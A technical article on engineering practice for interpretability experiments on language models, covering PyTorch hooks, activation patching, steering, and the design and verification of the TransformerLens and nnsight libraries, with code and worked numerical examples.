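# Engineering practices for experiments on the internals of language models

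## Reading and changing a language model's internal activations

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations on arrays of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can look at the array after any operation, overwrite it, and let the rest of the computation run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides the field's techniques into reading the internal state, which shows what a model represents, and changing it, which shows what the model uses. In both cases, the researcher writes code around a model that somebody else built, and much of the work is making sure the code read or changed the intended numbers.

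### One prompt through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards but still a common teaching example. It is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and consists mainly of a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights. The *GPT-2* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's open-source model library lists 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

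A tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer converts the prompt "Hello world" to 15496 and 995. With a space in front, the prompt becomes 18435 and 995, because the tokenizer treats a preceding space as part of the word. The model's input is an array, or tensor, of shape (1, 2), for one prompt in the batch and two token positions.

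The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. This sum, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains in its overview of GPT-2, is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. An activation is a vector that the model computes at a given layer and position, and the state of the residual stream after layer 6 at "world" is one example. Each layer makes two additions to the stream x, where LN (layer normalisation) rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread:

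```
x = x + Attention(LN(x))
x = x + MLP(LN(x))
```

Attention heads move information between positions, and according to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence, they are the only parts of a transformer that do. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head calculates weights for a position by taking the dot product of its query with each available key, then scaling and normalising the results. The head's output at that position is the weighted average of the values. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "Hello" gives weight 1 to itself, while "world" might give 0.7 to "Hello" and 0.3 to itself. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) writes these weights as a square matrix with zeros above the diagonal.

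The second addition comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and applies a non-linear function. It then projects the result back to 768 numbers so that it fits the residual stream, as described in Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)*.

After the last layer, a final normalisation and one more matrix turn each position's vector into 50,257 logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The logits at "Hello" score continuations of "Hello" alone, while the logits at "world" score continuations of the whole prompt. One run from tokens to logits is called a forward pass.

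| Step | Shape for "Hello world" |
|---|---|
| Token numbers | (1, 2) |
| Residual stream, at the start and after every layer | (1, 2, 768) |
| Queries, keys and values in one layer, each | (1, 12, 2, 64) |
| Attention weights in one layer | (1, 12, 2, 2) |
| Inside the MLP | (1, 2, 3072) |
| Output of attention or of the MLP | (1, 2, 768) |
| Logits | (1, 2, 50257) |

### How a forward hook works

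GPT-2 and most other open models run in PyTorch, a Python library that represents a model as a tree of modules. The whole model is a module, as is each layer and each MLP inside a layer. A forward hook is a function that a researcher attaches to one of these modules. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, when the program calls a module, any pre-hooks run first and may change the input, then the module's `forward` function computes the output, and then the forward hooks run.

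A PyTorch forward hook receives the module, its positional inputs and its output. If the hook returns anything other than `None`, that value replaces the output, and the rest of the model continues from it. Hooks on the same module run in the order they were registered, each on the result of the one before, so a reading hook registered before an editing hook records the unedited activation. Hooks run only when the program calls the module as `layer(x)`, and code that calls `layer.forward(x)` directly skips that module's hooks without a warning.

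These lines read the residual stream after one layer:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).eval()
inputs = tok("Hello world", return_tensors="pt")
layer = model.transformer.h[6]      # the seventh layer: counting starts at 0
saved = {}

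def read(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["h"] = h.detach().clone()             # shape (1, 2, 768)

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(read)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        model(**inputs)
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

And these change it, by adding a vector `v` of 768 numbers, multiplied by a number `c`, at every position:

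```python
def change(module, args, output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
        return (output[0] + c * v,) + output[1:]
    return output + c * v

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(change)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(**inputs).logits         # shape (1, 2, 50257)
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

The code tests for a tuple because some architectures return a layer's output as a bare tensor and others wrap it in a tuple. *nnterp* (2025) is a library that gives models of many architectures one set of names, and part of its purpose is to hide this difference.

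A hook can also edit the output in place. The line `h += c * v` writes into the memory that the next layer will read, so it takes effect even if the hook returns nothing. By contrast, `h = h + c * v` creates a new tensor, which has no effect unless the hook returns it. An in-place edit also changes every other variable that refers to the same memory, including any activation that an earlier hook saved without copying, which is why the reading example calls `clone()`.

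A hook stays on its module until the code calls `handle.remove()`. In PyTorch's demonstration on a small module, the first output number is −0.5059 without hooks, −1.0980 with two hooks attached, and −0.5059 again after they are removed. If the researcher forgets to remove a hook, or an error interrupts the program before the removal, the next baseline run will be modified too. Running the same notebook cell twice attaches the hook twice and adds the vector twice. The `try` and `finally` lines remove the hook even if an error interrupts the program, but they don't help if the researcher forgets to remove a hook elsewhere. A hook can also fail to take effect, because `torch.compile`, PyTorch's tool for speeding up models, by default does not detect changes to hooks after compilation, according to PyTorch's *torch.compiler nn module*.

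### Activation patching

Adding an arbitrary vector shows that an activation matters for something. Activation patching asks a narrower question by replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measuring the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. The clean run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations.
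2. The corrupted run processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the logits.
3. The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, while a hook overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Zhang and Nanda prefer it to the plain probability of "Paris", which can miss components that push against the right answer. To compare across prompts they normalise it:

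```
score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
```

where each word stands for that run's logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it restored the clean behaviour completely. With invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 |
| Patched | 13.2 | 12.0 | 1.2 |

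The score is (1.2 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 0.6. The patched model gives "Paris" about 3.3 times the probability of "Rome", while the corrupted model gave "Paris" about a twentieth of the probability of "Rome". A researcher repeats the patched run for every layer and position, which takes 120 runs for a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 small, and plots the scores as a heat map.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The denominator is worth checking before averaging scores. If the clean and corrupted prompts give nearly the same logit difference, a tiny effect produces a very large score. If the model gets the clean prompt wrong, the denominator can turn negative, so that a patch that improves the answer lowers the score. The Mamba study takes the absolute value of the denominator for this reason. The direction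 of the scale also varies. In *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that grade answers, 1.0 means that the patch has completely removed the model's preference.

The direction of the copy also affects what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls copying clean activations into the corrupted run denoising, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. Suppose the model needs both components A and B. Denoising A alone achieves nothing, since B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, denoising A restores the behaviour and noising A leaves it intact. Real models do contain such backup components. When *Interpretability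 in the Wild* disabled the three main heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro", which shows where the model represents the prompt's language. Replacing the Italian prompt with "The Louvre is in" shows where it represents the landmark instead. The way of corrupting the prompt also affects the size of the result. When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on factual questions, the peak effect was two to five times higher if they corrupted the prompt with random noise than if they swapped in another subject. They recommend the swap because noise can push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

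Copying activations position by position also requires the two prompts to line up token for token. *Interpretability in the Wild* used only names, places and objects that are one token long. Lincroft and colleagues counted four tokens for the single word "Colosseum" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

### Steering and sparse autoencoders

Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way:

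```
h' = h + c v
```

Here h is the original activation, v the steering vector, c a number that sets the strength, and h' the activation that the model continues with. The second hook above computes h'. One common way to get v is to average the activations over prompts that show a behaviour, then subtract the average over prompts that lack it. The right c depends on the lengths of h and v. If h has length 100 and v has length 1, c = 1 barely changes the activation, while c = 500 adds a vector five times as long as h, which then dominates the result.

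A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few of its units, which often number in the tens of thousands. Each unit, or feature, adds its own fixed direction to the rebuilt activation. Researchers try to work out what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it most.

### Generating text

A forward pass yields one new token, so to write a longer reply the program appends that token to the input and runs the model again. Attention needs only the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the model can store in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Generation then has a prefill phase, which processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache, and a decode phase, which produces the remaining tokens one at a time by feeding in only the newest token and reading the rest from the cache. A hook therefore receives tensors of different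 shapes in the two phases. If GPT-2 small writes ten tokens after "Hello world", a hook on one layer fires ten times, first with a tensor of shape (1, 2, 768) and then nine times with (1, 1, 768). The reading hook above would overwrite its saved activation each time and keep only the last.

### Why errors are silent

Most programming errors in reading or changing activations raise no exception because the array shapes are still compatible. The residual stream has the same shape after every layer, so code that uses an activation from the wrong layer still runs. This mistake is easy to make with Hugging Face's GPT-2, whose optional list of hidden states begins with the embeddings, so entry 6 is the output of layer `h[5]`. Similarly, a hook that runs `h = output[0]` and then `h += c * v` steers every prompt in the batch if the layer returns a tuple, but only the first prompt if it returns a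 bare tensor. Looking up "Paris" without its leading space when computing a logit difference measures a different token but still returns a number.

Incorrect code tends to produce results that look reasonable. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so neighbouring layers often hold similar vectors, and a heat map that is off by one layer can show much the same smooth bands as the correct one. A model steered at the wrong position may still write fluent text. The researcher usually has no known answer to check the results against, because the experiment is meant to find it.

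Software can check some properties that hold regardless of what the experiment finds. When *nnterp* loads a model, it tests that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1, that interventions affect the output, and that skipping layers preserves the order in which information can flow. Tests like these catch a hook that does nothing, but they would miss one that edits the wrong token.

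## TransformerLens: from rewritten models to wrapped ones

A hook written for GPT-2 does not run on Llama, because Hugging Face's code names the two models' parts differently. The seventh layer is `transformer.h[6]` in GPT-2 and `model.layers[6]` in Llama. GPT-2 also computes queries, keys and values with a single matrix, so a researcher who wants one head's query has to extract 64 numbers from a vector of 2,304.

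TransformerLens is an open-source Python library that hides such differences. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He was frustrated that the open-source tools of the time were good for using and training models but offered little for examining their internals. Its interface borrows heavily from Garcon, a tool Anthropic had built for the same purpose.

### One class for every model

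The library's original class, `HookedTransformer`, is a complete transformer implementation. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* describes it as having a hook point on every interesting activation. When a researcher loads GPT-2, the library fetches the weights from Hugging Face, renames and reshapes them, and uses them in its own forward pass rather than Hugging Face's.

This gave researchers the same names for activations in every model. `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` always refers to the residual stream entering layer 6, and `run_with_cache` returns the activations in a dictionary keyed by such names. The weights also have a uniform layout. Each layer's `W_Q` has shape (heads, model width, head width), so `W_Q[9]` is the query matrix of head 9. Because all models shared one implementation, a researcher could read the code once to learn exactly what a hook point held in any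 of them.

The drawback was that the rewritten model had to match the original in every detail, and sometimes it didn't. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0 brought a number of models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face's library, and version 2.15.1 corrected the way Llama models encode position. Anyone who had studied an affected model before the fix had studied a slightly different network from the original. In a smaller example, from a comment under *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, `HookedTransformer` overwrites epsilon, a constant in the denominator of the normalisation, so a modified GPT-2 that depends on an unusual epsilon needs extra lines of code to load correctly.

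### Wrapping the Hugging Face model

In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the 17 April 2026 announcement of the new version, maintainer Larson (2026) wrote that adding models was the library's biggest pain point. Version 3 introduced `TransformerBridge`, which keeps Hugging Face's implementation and puts hook points around its parts.

Each architecture needs an adapter, a Python class that translates between the two sets of names. As TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* sets out, an adapter defines some settings (for example, which kind of normalisation the model uses), a map from the library's component names to Hugging Face's, and rules for reshaping the weights. Part of the map for two architectures looks like this:

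| TransformerLens | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| `embed` | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` |
| `blocks` | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` |
| `ln1`, in each block | `ln_1` | `input_layernorm` |
| query, key and value | `attn.c_attn`, one matrix | `self_attn.q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` |
| `mlp.out` | `mlp.c_proj` | `mlp.down_proj` |
| `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

Every component then gets a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`. The residual stream entering layer 6 is now `blocks.6.hook_in`. For "Hello world" in GPT-2 small, the queries at `blocks.6.attn.q.hook_out` have shape (1, 2, 12, 64), with position before head. Hugging Face's attention code uses (1, 12, 2, 64), so an index copied from that code can select position 1 instead of head 1 without raising an error.

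An alias layer maps the old names to the new ones, so `hook_resid_pre` still works. Larson expects the aliases to last through version 3 but lists them as a candidate for removal in version 4. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, which used to name different vectors. `hook_attn_out` was the vector that attention adds to the residual stream, and `hook_resid_mid` was the stream after that addition. In GPT-2, subtracting the block's `hook_in` from `ln2.hook_in` gives the vector that attention added, so comparing a cached tensor with this difference shows which of the two it is.

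The number of models TransformerLens supported grew quickly once each architecture needed only an adapter. Version 2 supported about 200 models and the version 3 beta almost 5,000, according to Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, the page for a grant that paid for part of the work. The April release supported 9,000 models in 48 architectures. By September 2026, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* listed more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families.

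The bridge still rewrites part of the model for many architectures, recomputing attention in its own code to expose the attention weights. For others, such as Llama 4, it leaves the whole attention computation to Hugging Face.

### Weight processing

`HookedTransformer` also changed the weights as it loaded them. This weight processing is meant to make the model's internal activations easier to analyse without changing its outputs. Most of the steps deal with layer normalisation, which is applied to the residual stream before any matrix reads from it.

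For a vector x, layer normalisation followed by a matrix W with bias B computes:

```
n = (x − mean(x)) / sqrt(mean((x − mean(x))²))
y = (n * w + b) W + B
```

Here w and b are the scale and shift that the model learned in training, `*` multiplies entry by entry, and the tiny epsilon is left out. The vector n depends on x in a non-linear way. Everything after it is linear, so the scale and shift can move into the matrix:

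```
y = n W' + B'
W' = diag(w) W          (row i of W times w_i)
B' = b W + B
```

This step is called folding. It leaves y unchanged as long as every matrix that multiplies the normalised vector absorbs the same scale and shift: the query, key and value matrices after a layer's first normalisation, the MLP's input matrix after the second, and the unembedding (the matrix that produces the logits) after the last. TransformerLens' *further comments* points out that the entries of n always sum to zero, so the library can also subtract each column's mean from that column of W'. This changes each output by the column's mean times the sum of n, which is zero.

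Centring the writing weights relies on the same fact. If a component adds the same number k to all entries of x, then mean(x) also rises by k and n doesn't change. Every component that reads the stream normalises it first, so k doesn't affect what any of them computes. The library therefore adjusts the weights and biases of the embeddings, attention and MLPs once, so that whatever they write to the stream has zero mean. This removes one direction from the stream, the one in which all entries are equal.

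This fails for RMSNorm, which Llama and most newer models use, because RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean. For example, it turns (5, 1) into about (1.39, 0.28), but the centred vector (2, −2) into (1, −1). Folding the scale is still exact for RMSNorm, but TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module specifies that the accompanying bias folding and centring must be turned off.

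The unembedding can be centred because softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, ignores a constant added to every logit:

```
exp(l_i + k) / Σ_j exp(l_j + k) = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)
```

Subtracting the mean over the vocabulary from each row of the unembedding removes a constant shared by all the logits. This changes the logits but not the differences between them or the probabilities. An exception is a model that squashes its logits with a soft cap before the softmax, because a constant added before the squashing no longer cancels.

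Finally, the library folds the value biases. An attention head averages value vectors with weights that sum to 1, so adding the same bias to every value adds that bias to the average. Suppose that at "world" the head gives weight 0.7 to "Hello" and 0.3 to "world", their values before the bias are 2 and 4, and the bias is 1. The head computes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6, which equals 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 1. The library sets the value bias to zero in every head and adds its effect to the attention layer's output bias.

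### A model with two dimensions

An example model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. The embedding writes (1, 3) and an MLP adds (4, −2), so the stream is (5, 1). Its mean is 3 and the normalised vector n is (1, −1). The final normalisation has scale w = (2, 0.5) and shift b = (1, 1). The unembedding has no bias, and its rows are (1, 0, 2) and (2, 4, 0).

The raw model computes n * w + b = (3, 0.5) and then the logits:

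```
3 × (1, 0, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 4, 0) = (4, 2, 6)
```

Folding gives an unembedding with rows (2, 0, 4) and (1, 2, 0) and a bias of (3, 4, 2). From n = (1, −1) it produces the same logits:

```
(2, 0, 4) − (1, 2, 0) + (3, 4, 2) = (4, 2, 6)
```

Centring over the vocabulary changes the rows to (0, −2, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and the bias to (0, 1, −1). The logits become (0, −2, 2), each 4 lower than before.

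| | Raw | Processed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the embedding | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Written by the MLP | (4, −2) | (3, −3) |
| Residual stream | (5, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Output of the final normalisation | (3, 0.5) | (1, −1) |
| Logits | (4, 2, 6) | (0, −2, 2) |
| Probabilities | 0.117, 0.016, 0.867 | 0.117, 0.016, 0.867 |

The two models would write the same text, but almost everything a hook could read has changed.

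### What goes wrong when the coordinates differ

A vector or classifier made on one version of the model is generally wrong on the other, though how wrong depends on where it is applied. For example, suppose a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, adds the two entries of the residual stream and outputs "yes" if the sum is above 3. The sum is 6 on the raw stream and 0 on the processed stream, so the probe outputs "yes" only on the raw stream. An SAE's encoder computes thousands of such weighted sums, and a missing mean can switch features on or off.

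Steering the residual stream is less sensitive to the processing. The raw and processed streams differ only by a constant, which the next layer normalisation removes, so adding the same vector to either has the same effect on the output. The effect differs if the vector's length is set relative to that of the activation. The raw stream has length 5.1 and the processed one 2.8, so a vector half as long as the activation has length 2.55 in the first and 1.4 in the second.

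A steering vector added after a normalisation also has a different effect in the processed model. Adding (1, 0) to the output of the final normalisation raises the gap between the third and second logits by 2 in the raw model and by 4 in the processed one, because processing moved the scale of 2 into the matrix. To have the same effect in the processed model, the vector would have to be (0.5, 0).

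Setting a head's output to zero also gives different results in the two versions. In the raw model this removes the head's value bias, but in the processed model the bias has been moved from the head to the layer, so it remains. Queries, keys, attention weights and MLP activations are the same in both versions, apart from rounding. The residual stream is also the same in RMSNorm models, because centring does not apply to them. A pipeline that mixes up the two versions can therefore pass a test on Llama's residual stream and fail on GPT-2's.

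`HookedTransformer` applied the processing by default, and the bridge does not:

```python
a = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")                     # processed
b = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")  # raw
b.enable_compatibility_mode()                                     # now processed
```

TransformerLens' migration guide calls this the biggest behavioural change in version 3. The old hook names still work and the activations have the same shapes, so a researcher who replaces only the loading call gets no error, even though the activation values are different. Anyone who saves a steering vector, probe or SAE should save the processing settings, exact hook name and library version with it.

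### Checking a port against the original

Checking whether a rewritten or wrapped model is faithful requires giving it and the original the same input and comparing the numbers they produce. Reading the generated text is too weak a test because two models can pick the same token from quite different logits, a point Modular's *Logit comparison* makes in its advice on checking models against a trusted reference.

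This code makes the comparison for GPT-2 small, reusing `name` and `tok` from the earlier example:

```python
ids = tok("The Eiffel Tower is in", return_tensors="pt").input_ids
ref = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).float().eval()
port = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    name, device="cpu", dtype=torch.float32)

with torch.no_grad():
    want = ref(ids, output_hidden_states=True)
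    logits, cache = port.run_with_cache(ids)

for i in range(12):
    got = cache[f"blocks.{i}.hook_in"]
    print(i, (got - want.hidden_states[i]).abs().max().item())
print("logits", (logits - want.logits).abs().max().item())
```

Both models receive token IDs instead of a string because TransformerLens by default adds a beginning-of-text token to the start of a string, and Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer does not. Qwen tokenizers have no such token, so for a Qwen2.5-VL model the library inserted an end-of-turn marker instead. As a result, the model generated nothing until the maintainers turned the default off for that architecture.

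The comparison uses fp32, where rounding error is small enough for real mistakes to stand out. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the library's half-precision test of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002. Processing weights in reduced precision also rounds the rewritten values, and `HookedTransformer` logs a warning against it.

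TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark module* compares models part by part, with a default tolerance of 0.0001 in both absolute and relative terms. Under PyTorch's usual rule, the two tolerances add up:

```
|port − original| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |original|
```

Under this tolerance, a logit of −100 may be off by about 0.01, and a logit near zero by only 0.0001. The recorded results suggest that the tolerance is sensible. Many wrapped models match Hugging Face exactly, and one dialogue model, Blenderbot, came within 0.00002. Implementation errors often cause far larger differences. For example, the bridge's attention code at first assumed that every model encodes position as Llama does, by rotating pairs of numbers half a vector apart. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 rotates adjacent pairs instead, so its logits were off by up to 13.6 even though all the shapes matched.

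Comparing a port with the original model layer by layer shows where a mismatch begins. For one LongT5 checkpoint, the two agreed on 233 of 234 components and differed only at the unembedding. The published file did not contain that matrix, so Hugging Face initialized it randomly at every load, and no port could have matched it.

If the researcher intends to use processed weights, the test has to cover them too. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark` module compares the raw bridge first with Hugging Face and then with an unprocessed `HookedTransformer`. It then compares the bridge with `HookedTransformer` again with processing on, and also scores the quality of generated text. Arcee's Trinity-Nano passed the raw comparisons and the text test, but with processing on, its average loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose from 2.34 to 10.87. The maintainers blamed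 extra normalisations after attention and the MLP, and disabled folding for that architecture. The problem had not shown up in a tiny test model with random weights, probably because normalisation scales usually start at 1, and folding a scale of 1 changes nothing.

Faults also went undetected when part of the test suite did not run. The sweep over new models skipped the comparison with `HookedTransformer`, and so also skipped the only tests that switched processing on. A review later found that processing crashed on GLM models and gave slightly wrong probabilities on StarCoder2.

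In July 2026 the registry had 15,585 supported models, but only 1,109 of them, about 7%, had passed verification. The verification sweep ran on ordinary processors and could not handle models much above 10 billion parameters, so for several large families the maintainers tested only a miniature version. A researcher working on one of the big models should run the comparison before the experiment.

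### Rewriting or wrapping

The best argument for rewriting is that a researcher can understand the whole model. A single readable implementation exposes every intermediate result, including those that Hugging Face's faster attention code never stores. It is also unaffected by changes to somebody else's forward pass, which can break wrapped code. For example, when version 5 of Hugging Face's library dropped a function for setting up position encodings, the code of Dream, a text-diffusion model, stopped working until its TransformerLens adapter restored the function. Users of nnsight face the same risk because it also runs the original model code.

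Wrapping lets researchers experiment on the model people actually use. It also limits new errors to the code the wrapper adds, whereas a rewrite can be wrong anywhere. The ERNIE and BitNet errors were both in the recomputed attention. In BitNet's case, the code left out a normalisation and the logits were off by hundreds. Comparing each wrapped model with the original, which is already in memory, caught both errors.

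For a current model, wrapping is the better choice, and often the only one, since nobody has time to rewrite 140 architecture families and keep them correct. `HookedTransformer` remains a good way to learn how GPT-2 works, but it is a riskier base for new research because Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. TransformerLens' *Contributing* also warns that its acceptance tests are not working, so changes to its internals get almost no acceptance testing.

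## nnsight and nnterp: experiments on the original model code

nnsight is an open-source Python library from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project at Northeastern University. It runs a model's original code and has no transformer implementation of its own to keep faithful. A researcher who loads Llama through nnsight gets Hugging Face's Llama, including the attention code that TransformerBridge recomputes for many architectures. The price is that the experiment depends on Hugging Face's names and return types, which differ between architectures and sometimes change between releases.

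### Code inside a trace block

With plain PyTorch, the experiment goes into a hook function. With nnsight, it goes into a `with` block, in the style that NDIF's *nnsight* shows for version 0.8.4 (November 2026). This example saves the residual stream after one layer of GPT-2 small and adds a steering vector after a later one:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

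with model.trace("Hello world"):
    h = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()     # shape (1, 2, 768)
    model.transformer.h[8].output[:] += c * v
    logits = model.output.logits.save()          # shape (1, 2, 50257)
```

When Python reaches this block, the model has not run yet, so there is no output to save. The page for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight* explains how the library gets around this:

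1. nnsight captures the source code of the block and skips the block itself.
2. It starts the forward pass and runs the captured code in a separate thread.
3. When the code asks for `h[6].output`, the thread waits. Once the model has computed that layer, a PyTorch hook passes the tensor to the thread, which continues until it needs another value.
4. After the forward pass, nnsight keeps the values marked with `.save()` and discards the rest.

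In the example, the model computes layers 0 to 6 and pauses while the code saves `h`. It then computes layers 7 and 8, pauses for the addition, and continues from the edited stream. Inside the block, `h` is a real tensor, so the researcher can print it or use its values in an `if` statement.

The code must access values in the order the model computes them. If the first two lines of the block were swapped, the thread would try to access layer 6 after the model had passed it, and nnsight would raise an `OutOfOrderError`. A researcher who needs only early layers can call `tracer.stop()` to skip the rest of the forward pass. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* reports that the speedup is often two to five times on large models.

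### The earlier design

nnsight originally worked differently. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, the block ran before the model did. Asking for `.output` returned a proxy, a stand-in for a value that did not exist yet. Multiplying the proxy by 2 computed nothing. It added a multiplication to a list of pending operations, the intervention graph, and returned another proxy. At the end of the block, nnsight attached hooks to the modules involved and ran the model. It executed each part of the graph when the model reached the corresponding module, and then removed the hooks.

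Edges called getters carry values from the model's computation into the intervention graph, and edges called setters carry results back. The combined graph must not contain a cycle. For example, a researcher cannot copy the output of layer 8 into layer 6 of the same run, because layer 8 depends on layer 6. The experiment is also impossible in the current version, but there it is because the model has finished with layer 6 by the time layer 8 has an output.

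The graph let researchers write independent reads in any order and save the whole experiment as a JSON file. It also let nnsight check the operations on fake tensors, which have a shape and a number format but no data, before running the model. But printing a value inside the block showed only a proxy, and an ordinary `if` statement had no number to test. The current design supports ordinary Python but requires reads to be in the right order. This seems a good trade, since a read in the wrong order at least causes an error. The shape check is still available as `model.scan()`.

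### Running the same code on a larger model

NDIF also runs a service that hosts large models. Adding `remote=True` to the `trace` call sends the experiment there, so the researcher's computer needs only the model's configuration, not its weights.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service because interpretability research was lagging behind available models. They surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. They calculated that in 2024 the median released model had 10.3 times as many parameters as the median model studied.

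A very large model must be split across several GPUs, so each GPU holds only part of some activations. NDIF gathers the parts into a full tensor, applies the researcher's operations, and splits the result again, so code written for one GPU can work with tensors of the same shape when the model runs on several. Researchers share one loaded copy of each model and take turns using it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that the graph made this sharing safe, whereas Anthropic's Garcon ran arbitrary code and so needed a separate copy of the model for each user. That argument does not apply directly to the current version of nnsight, which captures ordinary Python code.

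The paper also compared nnsight with three other libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The task was activation patching on one batch of 32 prompts from the name-completion task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The times are in seconds:

| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
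| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens, then still built on rewritten models, took about three times as long to load, probably because it converts the weights. It was also nearly three times slower at patching GPT-2 XL, a difference the paper does not discuss. On Llama, the patching times were within about 6% of each other, so speed is a poor reason for choosing between these libraries on a local machine.

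The team tested the remote service on OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on their own machine grew almost in proportion to model size, while on NDIF it was negligible because the service had already loaded the models. Patching over the network added a roughly constant delay, but the remote run was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

They also compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model over many people's computers. Both ran on a server with one A6000 GPU, over a connection of about 60 MB per second. Ordinary inference took about the same time, but NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send activations to the researcher's computer and back. The same consideration applies to what a researcher saves on NDIF. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens, the residual stream after all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes up:

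```
32 × 20 × 32 × 4096 × 2 bytes ≈ 168 MB
```

At 60 MB per second, that takes 2.8 seconds to download. If the trace block computes the logit differences itself, the download is only 32 numbers.

Serving engines generate text far faster than any of these methods. *vLLM-Lens*, which announces a tool built on the serving engine vLLM, describes a test that generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B and saved one layer's residual stream at every token. The tool was 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face and 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM mode of nnsight 0.6.3. The tool's developers ran the test themselves, mostly with default settings.

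### When a layer's return type changes

Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple with the hidden state (the residual stream after that layer) as its first item, so hooks and nnsight code used `output[0]` to get it. Since 4.54, these layers return the hidden state as a plain tensor. `output[0]` still runs, but it now selects the hidden state for only the first prompt in the batch.

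Suppose Llama-3.1-8B processes four prompts of ten tokens each, and `probe` is a vector of 4,096 numbers:

| Code | Layer returns a tuple | Layer returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | (4, 10, 4096): all prompts | (10, 4096): the first prompt |
| `output[0][-1]` | (10, 4096): the last prompt | (4096): the last token of the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | (4, 4096): the last token of each prompt | (10): the last of the 4,096 numbers at each token |
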